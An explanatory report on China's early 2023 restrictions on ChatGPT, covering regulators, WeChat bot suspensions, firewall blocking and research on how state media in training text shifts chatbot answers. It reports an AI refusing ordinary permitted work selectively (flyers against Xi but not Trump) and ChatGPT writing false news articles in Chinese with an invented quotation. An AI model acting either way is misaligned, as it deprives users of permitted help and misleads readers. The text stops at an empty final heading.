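# China's early 2023 curbs on ChatGPT and the role of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department

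## Who controlled online speech in China and how people there reached ChatGPT

On 22 February 2023, Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business publication, reported that Chinese regulators had told Tencent, Ant Group and other large technology companies not to offer ChatGPT to the public. The San Francisco company OpenAI had released the chatbot less than three months earlier. Two days before the report, the state newspaper China Daily had warned that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation. China did not yet have rules specifically for chatbots, so officials relied on existing controls.

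The Business Post's *Don't offer ChatGPT services* (2023) relays a report that attributes the instruction to "regulators" without being more specific. Considering whether the Communist Party's propaganda officials were also involved requires knowing how the Chinese system divides control of online speech.

### The Central Propaganda Department and the internet regulator

The Central Propaganda Department is the office of the party's Central Committee in charge of ideology and media control. Its official English name has been "Publicity Department" since the early 1990s. Lingua Sinica's *A Growing Syllabus* attributes this wording to a wish to play down how political the department's daily work is. That work consists largely of "guidance", instructions that keep newspapers, magazines, online outlets, broadcasters, publishers and film companies in line with party policy.

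Most of the organisations that receive this guidance are not formally part of the department. *Engineers of the Human Soul* (Green, Ho and Mark, 2023), a study from the research arm of a US defence contractor, likens the department to the conductor of an orchestra. The department's direct powers have also grown. In 2018 the Central Committee moved the national film administration from the government to the department, which also manages China Media Group, formed by merging the main state broadcasters. A separate government agency, the National Radio and Television Administration, regulates broadcasting, though here too the personnel overlap. Caixin's *Cyberspace Watchdog Official Picked to Lead China’s Media Regulator* reported in May 2023 that the agency's new director was also a deputy head of the department.

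Since 2004, the department has also had a bureau that collects and analyses public opinion. The bureau has a division for online opinion and counterpart offices down to the county level. It is mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), however, that tells companies what their apps may carry.

The CAC writes regulations for online content and enforces them on companies. Its orders sometimes become public. In early February 2023, three weeks before the Nikkei report, Apple removed the social media app Damus from its Chinese app store at the CAC's demand, two days after the app became available there. Damus posted a copy of the notice, and Freedom House recorded the case in *Beijing’s impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba “golden shares”* (2023).

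The CAC is both a government agency and a party office. As a party office, it houses the staff of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a high-level body that sets internet policy. The Central Propaganda Department answers to a different body, the party's leading group for propaganda and ideology. In April 2023, Green and colleagues wrote that Xi Jinping chaired the commission. According to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say*, Xi gave the post to Cai Qi in the first half of that year without an announcement, so it is uncertain which of them held it in late February. On either account, the CAC answered to the commission and not to the Propaganda Department.

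Green and colleagues found that the duties of the top party groups overlap considerably and that how they coordinate policy is unclear. A decision by the Cyberspace Administration of China is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the Propaganda Department either wanted it or stayed out of it.

One of the two documented links between the department and the events of February 2023 is Zhuang Rongwen, who became a deputy head of the department in April 2018 and director of the CAC that August. *China Has Named a New Cyberspace Czar to Police Its Internet* (Tozer, 2018) reported the CAC appointment at the time. Zhuang held both posts in February 2023, so a senior official of the department ran the country's internet regulator. Green and colleagues do not name him, but two months after the episode they described the double post as the general practice and took it as a sign of close ties between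 the two organisations. The arrangement gave the department an obvious channel to the regulator, but it does not show that anyone used the channel for ChatGPT, or that the "regulators" in the Nikkei report were the CAC.

The other link is China Daily, an English-language newspaper that standard reference entries list as owned by the Central Propaganda Department. ThePrint, summarising the Nikkei story, called it "state-owned". This ownership makes the department's link to the warning about disinformation closer than its link to the instruction to Tencent and Ant. But newspapers publish much that their owners never specifically order, so ownership alone does not show who decided that China Daily should criticise ChatGPT.

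### What companies already had to do

Companies in China are responsible for the content they carry. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to stop the spread of prohibited information that their users publish, and to report it. According to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), WeChat (Tencent's messaging app), Alibaba, Baidu and others use software and human moderators to filter keywords and review audio and video, to satisfy regulators like the CAC.

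The state issues extensive rules but does not give companies one complete list of what to remove, and according to Freedom House each company keeps its own blacklist. A company that fears punishment for what appears on its platform has reason to remove a doubtful service before being told to, so the disappearance of a ChatGPT bot from WeChat in early 2023 could have resulted from either an order or ordinary caution.

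Officials also had more direct influence. Since 2015 state entities have bought "golden shares" in technology firms, typically stakes of about 1 percent that carry outsized rights, such as a board seat and a veto over key decisions. In early January 2023 one such entity bought into two subsidiaries of Alibaba, the e-commerce group affiliated with Ant. A new board member had the same name as a CAC official. The government was reportedly discussing a similar purchase with Tencent.

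Further rules took effect on 10 January 2023, covering "deep synthesis", or media that algorithms generate or alter. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, credits Tencent with popularising the term as a blander substitute for "deepfakes", which were the original worry. The rules cover text as well as images, audio and video. Generated content must "adhere to the correct political direction" and must not be used for fake news. Providers must register users under their real names and label output as synthetic where it might mislead the public. They must also file with the algorithm registry, a government database that collects security self-assessments and information on how algorithms work and what data they were trained on.

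Officials finalised the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. Sheehan calls the timing particularly poor, and the CAC soon decided that it needed rules written for chatbots. Still, the wording of the deep synthesis rules covered a WeChat account that answered questions with text from an OpenAI model. A hobbyist running such an account probably could not have complied in full, because the filing includes questions about training data and he was reselling the output of a model OpenAI had trained.

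The Central Propaganda Department was one of nine bodies that signed general guidance on algorithms in September 2021. It did not sign the binding regulation on recommendation algorithms that followed in December, nor the deep synthesis rules, which came from the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. The department therefore had a recognised interest in algorithm policy, but it had not issued the rules that a regulator could most readily have cited against a ChatGPT service in February 2023.

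### Four things that decided whether someone could use ChatGPT

Access to ChatGPT in China depended on OpenAI's own restrictions, the state's filtering of foreign websites, the tools people used to get around both, and intermediaries who let people use ChatGPT without those tools. Accounts of the period often describe ChatGPT as "banned" or "unavailable" in China without distinguishing between these factors.

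From the start, OpenAI did not accept Chinese customers. Within about a week of the release, Jiang noted in *OpenAI’s latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy* that registration required a foreign phone number. Ye (2023) reported for Reuters, in *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options*, that OpenAI also excluded users in Hong Kong, Iran, Russia and parts of Africa. OpenAI told Reuters that "conditions in certain countries" made it difficult or impossible to offer the service in keeping with its mission, but did not specify the conditions. Time interpreted this as an attempt to pre-empt Chinese censors. That may be right, but OpenAI also excluded Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's filtering system. People who wanted an account borrowed a number from a friend overseas or bought a ready-made login on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace.

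The **Great Firewall** is the system that blocks or filters foreign websites for users in mainland China. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) explains how it works. Equipment at the borders of the Chinese network inspects traffic for the names of forbidden sites at several stages. When a browser looks up a site's numerical address in the domain name system, the internet's directory, the firewall can inject a false answer. If the browser gets the correct address anyway, the site's name appears again in an unencrypted page request or in the opening message of an encrypted connection, and the firewall can then send both ends a forged signal that terminates the connection. These filters use different blocklists. The one for encrypted connections is the shortest, probably because that kind of filtering takes the most resources.

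A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, which hides the destination from the Great Firewall and the user's location from the site. A VPN could therefore help users get past both the firewall and OpenAI's geographical restrictions, but it could not supply a foreign phone number. The South China Morning Post called the legal position of people who used VPNs to reach foreign AI "murky".

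OpenAI also sold access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Third-party developers used it to connect WeChat accounts to the models, so a user could type a question into WeChat and receive the answer as an ordinary chat message. Feng notes in *ChatGPT ban* that these users needed neither a VPN nor a foreign phone number. Dozens of these accounts appeared, and at least one charged 9.99 yuan (about $1.47) for 20 questions.

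Ye found the models behind ChatGPT "relatively accessible" in China even though the app was unavailable, because businesses, too, could reach them with proxy tools, or through existing partnerships with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Proximai, a company in Shenzhen, added a character based on OpenAI's technology to its game-like social app in December 2022. OpenAI did not cut off API access from China until July 2024.

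Some intermediaries were already censoring OpenAI's models for the Chinese market before any reported instruction to shut down. When Reuters asked ChatGPT for its thoughts on Xi Jinping, it replied that it had no personal opinions and set out a range of views. One of the WeChat bots answered the same question with a notice that the conversation violated the rules. Proximai's founder said that his platform would also filter what users saw.

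Because of the WeChat services, an instruction to Tencent would have been useful even to a regulator that already had the Great Firewall. A person chatting with a WeChat account is connecting to a Chinese platform, so their traffic contains no foreign site name for the firewall to detect. Blocking OpenAI's website would not have stopped the conversation as long as the developer had a working path to the API, but Tencent could end it by suspending the account.

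### When the firewall blocked the website

Sources disagree on whether ChatGPT's own website was open in China in early 2023. On 11 February, Ye wrote that Chinese authorities were not blocking OpenAI or ChatGPT. Freedom House, in an analysis that also ran in The Diplomat on 21 February, said the Great Firewall had not blocked the tool yet. The Georgetown Security Studies Review said ChatGPT was accessible in China "only through" a VPN after the Nikkei report, which readers could easily take to mean that the firewall blocked it.

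These statements conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI itself was blocking users in China. People used VPNs to get around that block, so someone could need a VPN for ChatGPT even when China's firewall did not block the site.

Later testing dates the block more precisely. Chiu (2024), writing for the news site Rest of World, had early access to GFWeb, a platform that sends test traffic across the Chinese border and records which domain names trigger the firewall. Its data put the blocking of ChatGPT's domain at 2 March 2023. This is better evidence than a passing remark by a journalist or analyst because it comes from systematic testing of the firewall. The exact day is still slightly uncertain. Hoang and Feamster, who built GFWeb, say it tests hundreds of millions of domains a month, so it could first detect a block some days after it began. The firewall's separate blocklists could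 also cause errors, because a site can be open to one kind of request and closed to another.

The firewall therefore most likely began blocking the website between the last third of February and 2 March. The website was probably still unfiltered when Nikkei Asia published its report on 22 February, and OpenAI's own policy was keeping most people in China from signing up.

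## How access was closed between December 2022 and February 2023

Tencent closed part of the WeChat route in December 2022, more than two months before the Nikkei report, starting with mini programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat. Deng's *WeChat kicks out ChatGPT apps after third-party services flourished on Tencent platform* reported that by Friday 16 December a WeChat search for "ChatGPT" no longer returned any of them. One program displayed a notice that it had suspended service because its content "did not fall within the scope of the platform's open service". Dao Insights' *Tencent restricts ChatGPT mini programs on Wechat* translates the phrase as "the platform's unopened service scope". This is clumsier but probably better conveys Tencent's meaning, that WeChat had not opened this category of service to outside developers. In either translation, the notice cited Tencent's own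 terms and no law, and Tencent did not explain further.

### Whether Tencent first acted alone

Until that week Tencent had allowed these mini programs, and the ones that disappeared had presumably passed the review required before a mini program goes live. Tencent's cloud business had also hosted a guide, Tencent Cloud Developer's *How to Develop a ChatGPT WeChat Mini Program*, which explained how to apply for a mini program account, obtain an OpenAI account and API key, build a page with a box for questions, set up a server that passes each question to OpenAI, and submit the result for a review lasting one to seven working days. For heavier traffic it suggested Tencent's own cloud gateway. The guide noted that OpenAI did not serve China but evidently did not present this as an obstacle.

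Tencent may have changed its mind without being ordered to. It had already had trouble with Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot that was popular in China. According to Deng's article, Xiaoice disappeared from QQ, Tencent's older chat service, in 2017 and from WeChat two years later, after it had criticised the Chinese government in some conversations. Anyone at Tencent who remembered this had reason to worry about ChatGPT, which was far more fluent and controlled by a foreign company.

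None of the December reports mentions an instruction from the authorities. The claim that there was one came later, from Nikkei's Japanese-language newspaper, the Nihon Keizai Shimbun. Lee summarised its story for a South Korean business daily in *Chinese Communist Party 'Bans ChatGPT'... Concerns Over Criticism Like "Lifelong Rule"*. According to an anonymous source in the Chinese technology industry, Tencent had blocked access to ChatGPT on WeChat in December following a directive. The English version of Lee's article gives the date as "December 12", which fits because it was the Monday of the week in which Deng found the programs gone. But Korean and Japanese both write December as "month 12", so the number may be a translation error.

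If the source was right, officials stepped in within about two weeks of ChatGPT's release. That was before the deep synthesis rules took effect and two months before China Daily published its warning, so neither can have prompted the directive. If the source was wrong, Tencent made a commercial decision to avoid trouble, and the authorities followed in February. One anonymous source, relayed at second hand, is not enough to settle the matter. The notice on the suspended program does not help much either, because Tencent could have cited its terms of service whether or not it was acting under orders.

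The December removals were only partial. Deng found that the developers' official WeChat accounts were still available that Friday. Pandaily's *Tencent’s WeChat Restricts ChatGPT Mini Programs* (2022) found that tutorials for connecting ChatGPT to an ordinary WeChat chat were also still up, although they warned of certain risks, and WeChat had shut some accounts for suspicious activity.

### The February suspensions

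Demand and the number of people selling access both grew over the next two months. *China Chases Chatbots*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described Chinese firms rushing to profit from "ChatGPT fever". On WeChat, sales of access had largely moved to the public accounts that Tencent had left alone in December, but mini programs had also returned.

The next round of closures began over the weekend of 18 and 19 February. Two services, Shenlan BL and AI Duihua, separately told their users that ChatGPT access had become "unavailable". By Wednesday 22 February several more had closed. Feng checked the accounts that day for the South China Morning Post, and CNN compiled its own list, which the Kenyan news site Citizen Digital carried in *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (2023). Together the two reports cover seven services.

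| Service | What happened | Reason given to users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPTRobot | Mini program suspended | "Violating relevant laws and regulations" |
| AIGC Chat Robot | Program suspended | Violation of laws and regulations, none of them named |
| ChatgptAiAi and Chat AI Conversation | ChatGPT service taken offline | "Relevant business changes" and policy changes |
| Shenlan BL | ChatGPT access withdrawn, users sent to a new account | "Various reasons" |
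| AI Duihua | ChatGPT access withdrawn, users sent to a new account | None |
| Yibai Technology | Button for starting ChatGPT removed | None reported |

The notices that mention laws appear to be suspensions by the platform, unlike the December notice, which mentioned only the scope of WeChat's services. The vaguer ones seem to come from operators who shut down their own services, though an operator who had received a private warning might have written the same thing. "Policy changes" could refer to government, Tencent or OpenAI policy.

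Shenlan BL and AI Duihua asked users to move to new public accounts offering the same service, and Feng found both accounts working on Wednesday afternoon. The operators seem to have been trying to stay ahead of a platform that was suspending accounts one at a time. They would probably not have reopened under another name within days if they had believed that the state had banned the whole business and knew who they were.

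At least two services had already withdrawn when the state-run China Daily published its warning on Monday 20 February. The warning therefore cannot have caused those withdrawals, although the same official decision could have prompted both.

### What Nikkei Asia reported

Nikkei Asia's story appeared on the Wednesday, and two days later The Business Post, a Bangladeshi newspaper, ran a long version of it, *China tells big tech cos not to offer ChatGPT services* (2023). "People with direct knowledge of the matter" had told Nikkei that regulators had instructed Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT services on their platforms, either directly or through third parties. In practice, the instruction affected outside developers on WeChat, because neither company offered ChatGPT itself. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had all been careful to say that their planned products would resemble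 ChatGPT but not contain it.

The same sources said technology companies would have to report to regulators before launching their own ChatGPT-like services. This requirement placed a condition on Chinese chatbots but did not ban them, a distinction missing from some later accounts.

Nikkei added that Tencent, under regulatory pressure, had suspended several third-party services whether or not they were connected to ChatGPT. Some were copycats that used the name without the model. Suspending them too makes sense for a company trying to show that it had complied, because the name was visible to anyone searching WeChat and Tencent could not easily tell which model an account used.

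Two executives at large technology companies spoke to Nikkei anonymously. One had assumed from the beginning that "ChatGPT can never enter China due to issues with censorship" and that the country would need its own versions. The other said his company would not have added ChatGPT even without a ban. The company had already been a target of the crackdown on technology firms in the preceding years, and it considered the chatbot's responses "uncontrollable". Some users would certainly ask politically sensitive questions, and the platform would be held responsible for the replies.

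That second remark is good evidence about motive and supports the possibility that Tencent needed no order in December, but it is weaker evidence that an order existed. The executive spoke of "such a ban" as a fact, but he may have been responding to what the reporter had just told him, and it is unclear from the story whether his own company had received a warning. OpenAI, Alibaba, Tencent and Ant did not immediately respond to Nikkei's questions.

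Nikkei Asia's story, as The Business Post carried it, does not give the date of the regulators' instruction. Georgetown Security Studies Review wrote that regulators told the companies "on February 22", but that is the date of Nikkei Asia's story. If the Japanese newspaper's source was right about December, the instruction to Tencent may have been two months old by then, or officials may have had to repeat it because new services kept appearing.

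### Whether anyone else confirmed it

Most of the coverage that followed repeated Nikkei. Business Insider's *Beijing pulls the plug on ChatGPT* (2023) attributed the order to Nikkei's unnamed sources and got no immediate reply from OpenAI or Tencent, which it had contacted outside office hours. Its headline gave the motive as fear of US disinformation, which was China Daily's complaint, whereas Nikkei had reported alarm at uncensored replies. Tech Wire Asia (2023) also relied on Nikkei, but its headline was about China denying its technology giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services, which is nearly the opposite of requiring them to report such services first. Reports also often named Alibaba instead of Ant Group, its much smaller affiliate, as the Georgetown account did. None of these articles adds a source, so their number is not evidence of whether the order was real.

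The sourcing of Bloomberg's report of 23 February is less clear. The version printed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said local apps and websites had received orders to end services that allowed the use of ChatGPT, "according to stories in various Chinese and foreign publications", some of which had since been deleted. This is the only sign of reporting beyond Nikkei's, and it describes a wider instruction, to apps and websites generally and not only to two named companies. But Bloomberg did not name the publications or claim sources of its own, and the Chinese stories may only have been translations of Nikkei's. The deletions suggest that somebody in China did not want the matter discussed, but that is true of many subjects there. Caixin, a mainland Chinese business news group, ran Bloomberg's article in English on 24 February as *China’s AI Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Chatbot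 Ban* (2023) and left it up.

Feng's reporting comes closest to independent support. An operator whose ChatGPT service was still running told the newspaper that regulators had asked it not to speak to the media, so officials had been in touch with at least one of these small businesses by 22 February. But Feng did not report that regulators had told the operator to close, and presented the blocked accounts as raising the question of an official clampdown, not as proof of one.

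Others were openly cautious. CNN said it was "unclear what prompted these closures". *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, in the English-language China newsletter Pekingnology, mentioned the Nikkei report but added in brackets, "This is not a confirmation of the report". Seven weeks later, in April, Gordon (2023) stated as fact in Fortune that China had blocked ChatGPT's website, but still wrote that it had "reportedly" told Tencent and Alibaba not to offer access.

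No outlet appears to have independently confirmed the instruction, but it is more likely than not that regulators gave one. Nikkei's sources claimed direct knowledge, Tencent was citing legal violations in the same week, and an official request for silence is hard to explain if the authorities had no interest in these services. The exact wording, the date and the full list of companies are much less certain.

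### Which regulator

The CAC is the obvious candidate for Nikkei's unnamed "regulators", given its usual work. Its later rules for public chatbots also included a duty to register, which resembles the duty to report that Nikkei described. This is only an inference, and another body could have made the decision, such as the industry ministry or the police ministry, which issued the deep synthesis rules jointly with the CAC.

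There is less evidence connecting the Central Propaganda Department with the order. No leaked directive about ChatGPT seems to have surfaced, and no known account of the curbs attributes them to the department. Other directives do leak. China Digital Times (2022), a site that publishes censorship instructions, posted one dated 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT's release. It asked media outlets to spread widely four articles that it said the Propaganda Department had forwarded, including one on "Western Internet Trolls". The articles responded to the protests then taking place across China.

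That directive is an example of the department's ordinary media guidance. An instruction to Tencent to suspend accounts would be different. The lack of a leaked order about ChatGPT is weak evidence in any case, because only some instructions leak. Even a leaked order might not have shown who gave it, since China Digital Times removed the issuing body's name from that directive to protect its source.

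### Share prices and the science ministry

Investors reacted to the news on Thursday 23 February. Beijing Haitian Ruisheng, which produces data for AI developers, closed 8.4 percent lower. Hanwang Technology fell by the daily limit of 10 percent, and Beijing Deep Glint lost 5.5 percent. CNN linked the falls to the removal of the WeChat services. The reported ban may have set off the selling that day, but investors were already nervous. Haitian Ruisheng had more than tripled since the start of the year and Hanwang had more than doubled in a month. The Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, had warned on its front page against joining the rally blindly. Deep Glint had been slipping since it told investors earlier in February that it could not offer ChatGPT-related services.

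Baidu's shares, by contrast, rose as much as 1.6 percent in Hong Kong. On the day of the Nikkei report, its chief executive, Robin Li, told analysts that the company planned to open its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public in March. Steven Leung, a director at the brokerage UOB Kay Hian, called the reported ban "very positive for Baidu", but expected investors to be somewhat wary of further restrictions on the technology.

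On Friday 24 February, a Reuters journalist asked about ChatGPT at a government press conference. Chen Jiachang, head of the Ministry of Science and Technology's high-technology department, replied that large language models had already acquired certain features of general AI and that ChatGPT had "vast possibilities for utilization in diverse sectors", in Pekingnology's translation. He promised support for research and wider use of AI in the economy, along with a governance system to keep it secure and controllable. In the remarks that Pekingnology translated, neither he nor the minister, Wang Zhigang, mentioned an instruction to Tencent or Ant. The ministry promotes research and does not police what apps carry, so its praise for the technology was compatible with another agency's order against a foreign service.

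Accounts of what Wang said differ. Silicon UK's *China Restricts Access To ChatGPT, But Praises AI Potential*, drawing on Reuters, reports him as saying that ethical concerns should not limit technologies like ChatGPT too much, although every technological achievement has "two sides". Pekingnology's translation includes the remark about two sides but not the one about limits. In that version, Wang says only that China takes ethical measures with any new technology so that it brings benefits and does no harm.

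## What state media said about ChatGPT and what it meant for Chinese chatbots

China Daily published its warning about ChatGPT on 20 February 2023 in short social media posts and a longer video. Its Twitter post, reproduced by the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, said ChatGPT could "potentially amplify" a US disinformation campaign. The post cited an unnamed expert as saying that "only few articles can influence the output of ChatGPT on specific questions". China Daily reporter Meng Zhe spoke of "growing concern" that the chatbot could "provide a helping hand to the US government" in spreading disinformation and manipulating global narratives.

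The Verge's *China regulators rein in AI chatbots over fears of uncensored replies* describes the video, which China Daily posted on YouTube. In it, another reporter, Xu-Pan Yiyu, asked ChatGPT about Xinjiang, the western region home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. The chatbot replied with "reports of human rights abuses", including mass internment in re-education camps and forced labour. Xu-Pan called this "perfectly in line with US talking points".

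It is plausible that the people who write the text a chatbot learns from have some influence over its answers, and exerting it would take little effort if a handful of articles were enough. ChatGPT's answer on Xinjiang matched what US officials say, and China Daily concluded that the chatbot could help Washington. But an answer can agree with the US government and still be accurate. It would be disinformation only if it were false, and ChatGPT had told Xu-Pan only that there were reports of abuses, which was true.

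China Daily was probably applying an existing accusation to the newly popular ChatGPT. In November 2022, fact-checkers at Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster that the US government funds, examined a claim that the United States was using AI to manipulate facts about Xinjiang. According to their article, *Is the US using AI to manipulate facts about Xinjiang?*, the two studies at issue documented surveillance and forced labour in the region, along with Chinese attempts to cover them up.

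### Other official comment

Other officials and state outlets were less concerned with Washington that month. On 16 February, Hangzhou residents shared a screenshot of a fake city government notice written by ChatGPT. It said the city would stop restricting private cars by number plate from 1 March. *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023) attributes the confusion to how well the chatbot imitated the prose of local officials. Two days earlier, the fact-checking team at The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, had asked how chatbots would affect the fight against false information. Zhou Baohua, a journalism professor at Fudan University, answered that identifying machine-written text would not be enough if the public could not tell good news outlets from bad ones.

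The police later acted on the same concern. *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (Hamilton, 2023) reported in May that they had detained a man for allegedly using ChatGPT to invent a train crash. The detention was one of the first enforcement actions under a recent law, presumably the deep synthesis rules that had taken effect in January. In both cases the problem was a falsehood that people in China had created and shared with each other, with no foreign government involved.

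Some official comment was enthusiastic. On 13 February the Beijing city government promised to support companies building "large models comparable to ChatGPT" and said it had opened 15,880 public datasets to AI firms. China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, interviewed students and lecturers who mostly saw ChatGPT as a useful assistant. The Securities Times expressed concern about share prices. Bloomberg's article in Caixin described Beijing as making the public aware of "its displeasure with ChatGPT", but this did not extend to chatbots in general. In the week of China Daily's warning, Fudan University's chatbot, MOSS, went viral and then crashed, which CNN (2023) attributed to too many users.

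### Whether ChatGPT's answers follow its training text

China Daily's argument depends on three claims that each need separate evidence: that ChatGPT's answers reflect its training text, that this text leans towards a Western view, and that the US government uses the resulting answers.

There was already evidence that training text matters. Freedom House pointed to a 2021 study by Margaret Roberts and Eddie Yang, who compared a language-processing algorithm trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia with one trained on the online encyclopedia of Baidu, the Chinese search company. The Wikipedia version associated terms like "democracy" with words such as "stability", while the Baidu version associated them with words such as "chaos".

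On 24 February 2023, four days after China Daily's posts, Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers tested ChatGPT. Two staff members each asked it the same 14 questions in English, in traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau) and in simplified Chinese (used in mainland China). Radio Free Asia's *What happens when ChatGPT meets censorship?* analyses the answers to four of the questions.

| Question | English | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese |
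|---|---|---|---|
| Do the Xinjiang camps exist? | Yes, without qualification, both times | Gave both the official position and foreign criticism | Gave both, with more detail on forced labour and physical abuse |
| What happened at Tiananmen Square? | A "massacre", with hundreds to thousands dead | A "political demonstration", with hundreds to thousands dead | A "political crisis", with official casualty figures |
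| Why did the Great Famine occur? | 15 to 45 million dead | 15 to 45 million dead | "Millions" dead, in one of two answers |
| What mistakes did the Dalai Lama make? | Declined to judge | Not reported | Declined once, mentioned a "rebellion" once |

The test was small, with only two answers per version, too few to average out the variation in ChatGPT's wording between sessions. The choice of four questions from 14 is also unexplained. Still, most of the differences are in the direction one would expect if the chatbot had learned about China from different texts in each language. The Xinjiang answers fit this explanation less well, because the simplified Chinese ones contained the most detailed criticism.

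NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, got a starker result in April. Wang (2023), in *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English*, asked the chatbot for news articles promoting seven false stories, such as the claim that the US government had staged the 2019 Hong Kong protests. ChatGPT refused six of the seven requests in English but wrote all seven articles in both simplified and traditional Chinese. One of the Chinese articles included an apparently invented quotation from a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson.

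These requests tested how readily ChatGPT refuses to write falsehoods, not what it tells someone who asks an ordinary question. ChatGPT also did as badly in traditional Chinese as in simplified, although mainland censors have far less control over writing in traditional characters. Weaker safety training in Chinese would explain this better than the text ChatGPT was trained on. Zhang's newsletter quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike saying the company had "almost exclusively trained on English" when it taught an earlier model to follow instructions.

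The best evidence on how state media in training text affects a chatbot's answers came three years later, from an experiment. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2 13b, an open Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on Chinese news, including articles that newspapers had printed from government scripts. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects had a smaller effect. The original model's output described China as an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the output described it as "a democratic country".

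China Daily's expert was therefore right that articles can sway answers, but the experiment does not support "only few", since it used 6,400 articles and the small model had little other Chinese text to dilute them. A few articles can matter much more when a chatbot searches for documents before answering. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. ChatGPT did not search the web in February 2023, so the expert's remark applies better to later chatbots than to the one China Daily was criticising.

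### Whether the text leans Western

English dominated the web. In 2021, it made up 60.4 percent of content on the ten million top-ranked websites and Chinese made up 1.4 percent, according to a Peking University professor's figures, which Zhang translates from a Chinese business reporter's account. Yun-Nung Chen, a computer scientist at National Taiwan University, told Radio Free Asia that ChatGPT naturally answers English questions from a Western point of view because its training data contained that view much more often.

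Some of the English text does come from the US government. Li and colleagues counted state media pages in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models. Their broad definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters like the BBC. US outlets ranked first, with 15.7 million English pages, and Chinese outlets ranked tenth, with 2.35 million. About nine million of the US pages came from the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, nearly four times the Chinese total. But state media from all countries together never exceeded about 0.6 percent of the English pages, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained ChatGPT on.

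The balance is different in Chinese training data. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training collection, for documents that shared long runs of words with state-coordinated news. They compared these documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas that Alibaba built, reportedly with the Central Propaganda Department. More than 3.1 million documents matched, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. They made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese collection, but as much as 24 percent of the documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12 percent of the matches were on known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread through copies on other sites.

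The researchers attribute the scripts to the Central Propaganda Department. Its routine media guidance has therefore ended up in text that developers use to train chatbots. Commercial models were apparently trained on it too. When given the first half of a distinctive state media phrase, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it between 3 and almost 10 percent of the time. China Daily had described influence in the opposite direction. These findings are not evidence that the department was involved in the instruction to Tencent.

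Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a model behind the early ChatGPT, the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the replies without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese-language one more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, their choices were no better than chance. The pattern held for questions from real users, and it was stronger in the larger GPT-4o.

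*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) also found that every model it tested moved towards pro-China positions in Mandarin, though it calls this an association, not a proven cause. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship by comparing answers in simplified and traditional Chinese. The experiment with scripted articles makes it likely that state control is part of the explanation, but people writing in Chinese might be kinder to China than people writing in English even without censors. China Daily's description of ChatGPT as Western in outlook therefore fits its English answers much better than its Chinese ones.

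### Whether Washington made use of it

Neither the posts nor The Verge's account of the video offered evidence that the US government had tried to shape ChatGPT's answers. China Daily said only that ChatGPT "could" help. The presence of Voice of America pages in a training collection does not show intent either, since the broadcaster wrote them for human audiences. Waight and colleagues are similarly cautious about China. They believe its influence on the models has so far been "indirect and unintentional".

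A later test weighs against the idea that American chatbots are a US government mouthpiece. Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for material criticising political leaders. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five protest flyers requested against President Trump and refused all five against Xi Jinping. The test involved another company's model, years after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot establish how OpenAI's model behaved in 2023, but it does show that an American chatbot can be more protective of China's leader than of its own country's.

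On 12 April 2023, seven weeks after its warning about ChatGPT, China Daily cited the chatbot in a video claiming that the United States ran a laboratory in Kazakhstan and, to harm China, was secretly studying how viruses pass from camels to humans. The video showed ChatGPT's reply to a question in Chinese about who had helped Kazakhstan establish the laboratory, which was that the US Department of Defense funded it. Wang (2023), in *Beijing Deploys ChatGPT to Advance 'Biolabs' Disinformation Narrative*, believed this was the first time Chinese state media had cited a chatbot as an authority on the news.

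The United States had helped create the laboratory and had once funded it. But in 2020 the Kazakh foreign ministry said that Kazakhstan alone owned and funded it, and that only Kazakh specialists worked there. ChatGPT's answer was therefore out of date, and even a correct answer about funding would not have shown that anyone was developing a weapon. China Daily had said in February that a few articles could sway the chatbot, so by its own account it had no good reason to trust ChatGPT in April.

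### What the commentary signalled

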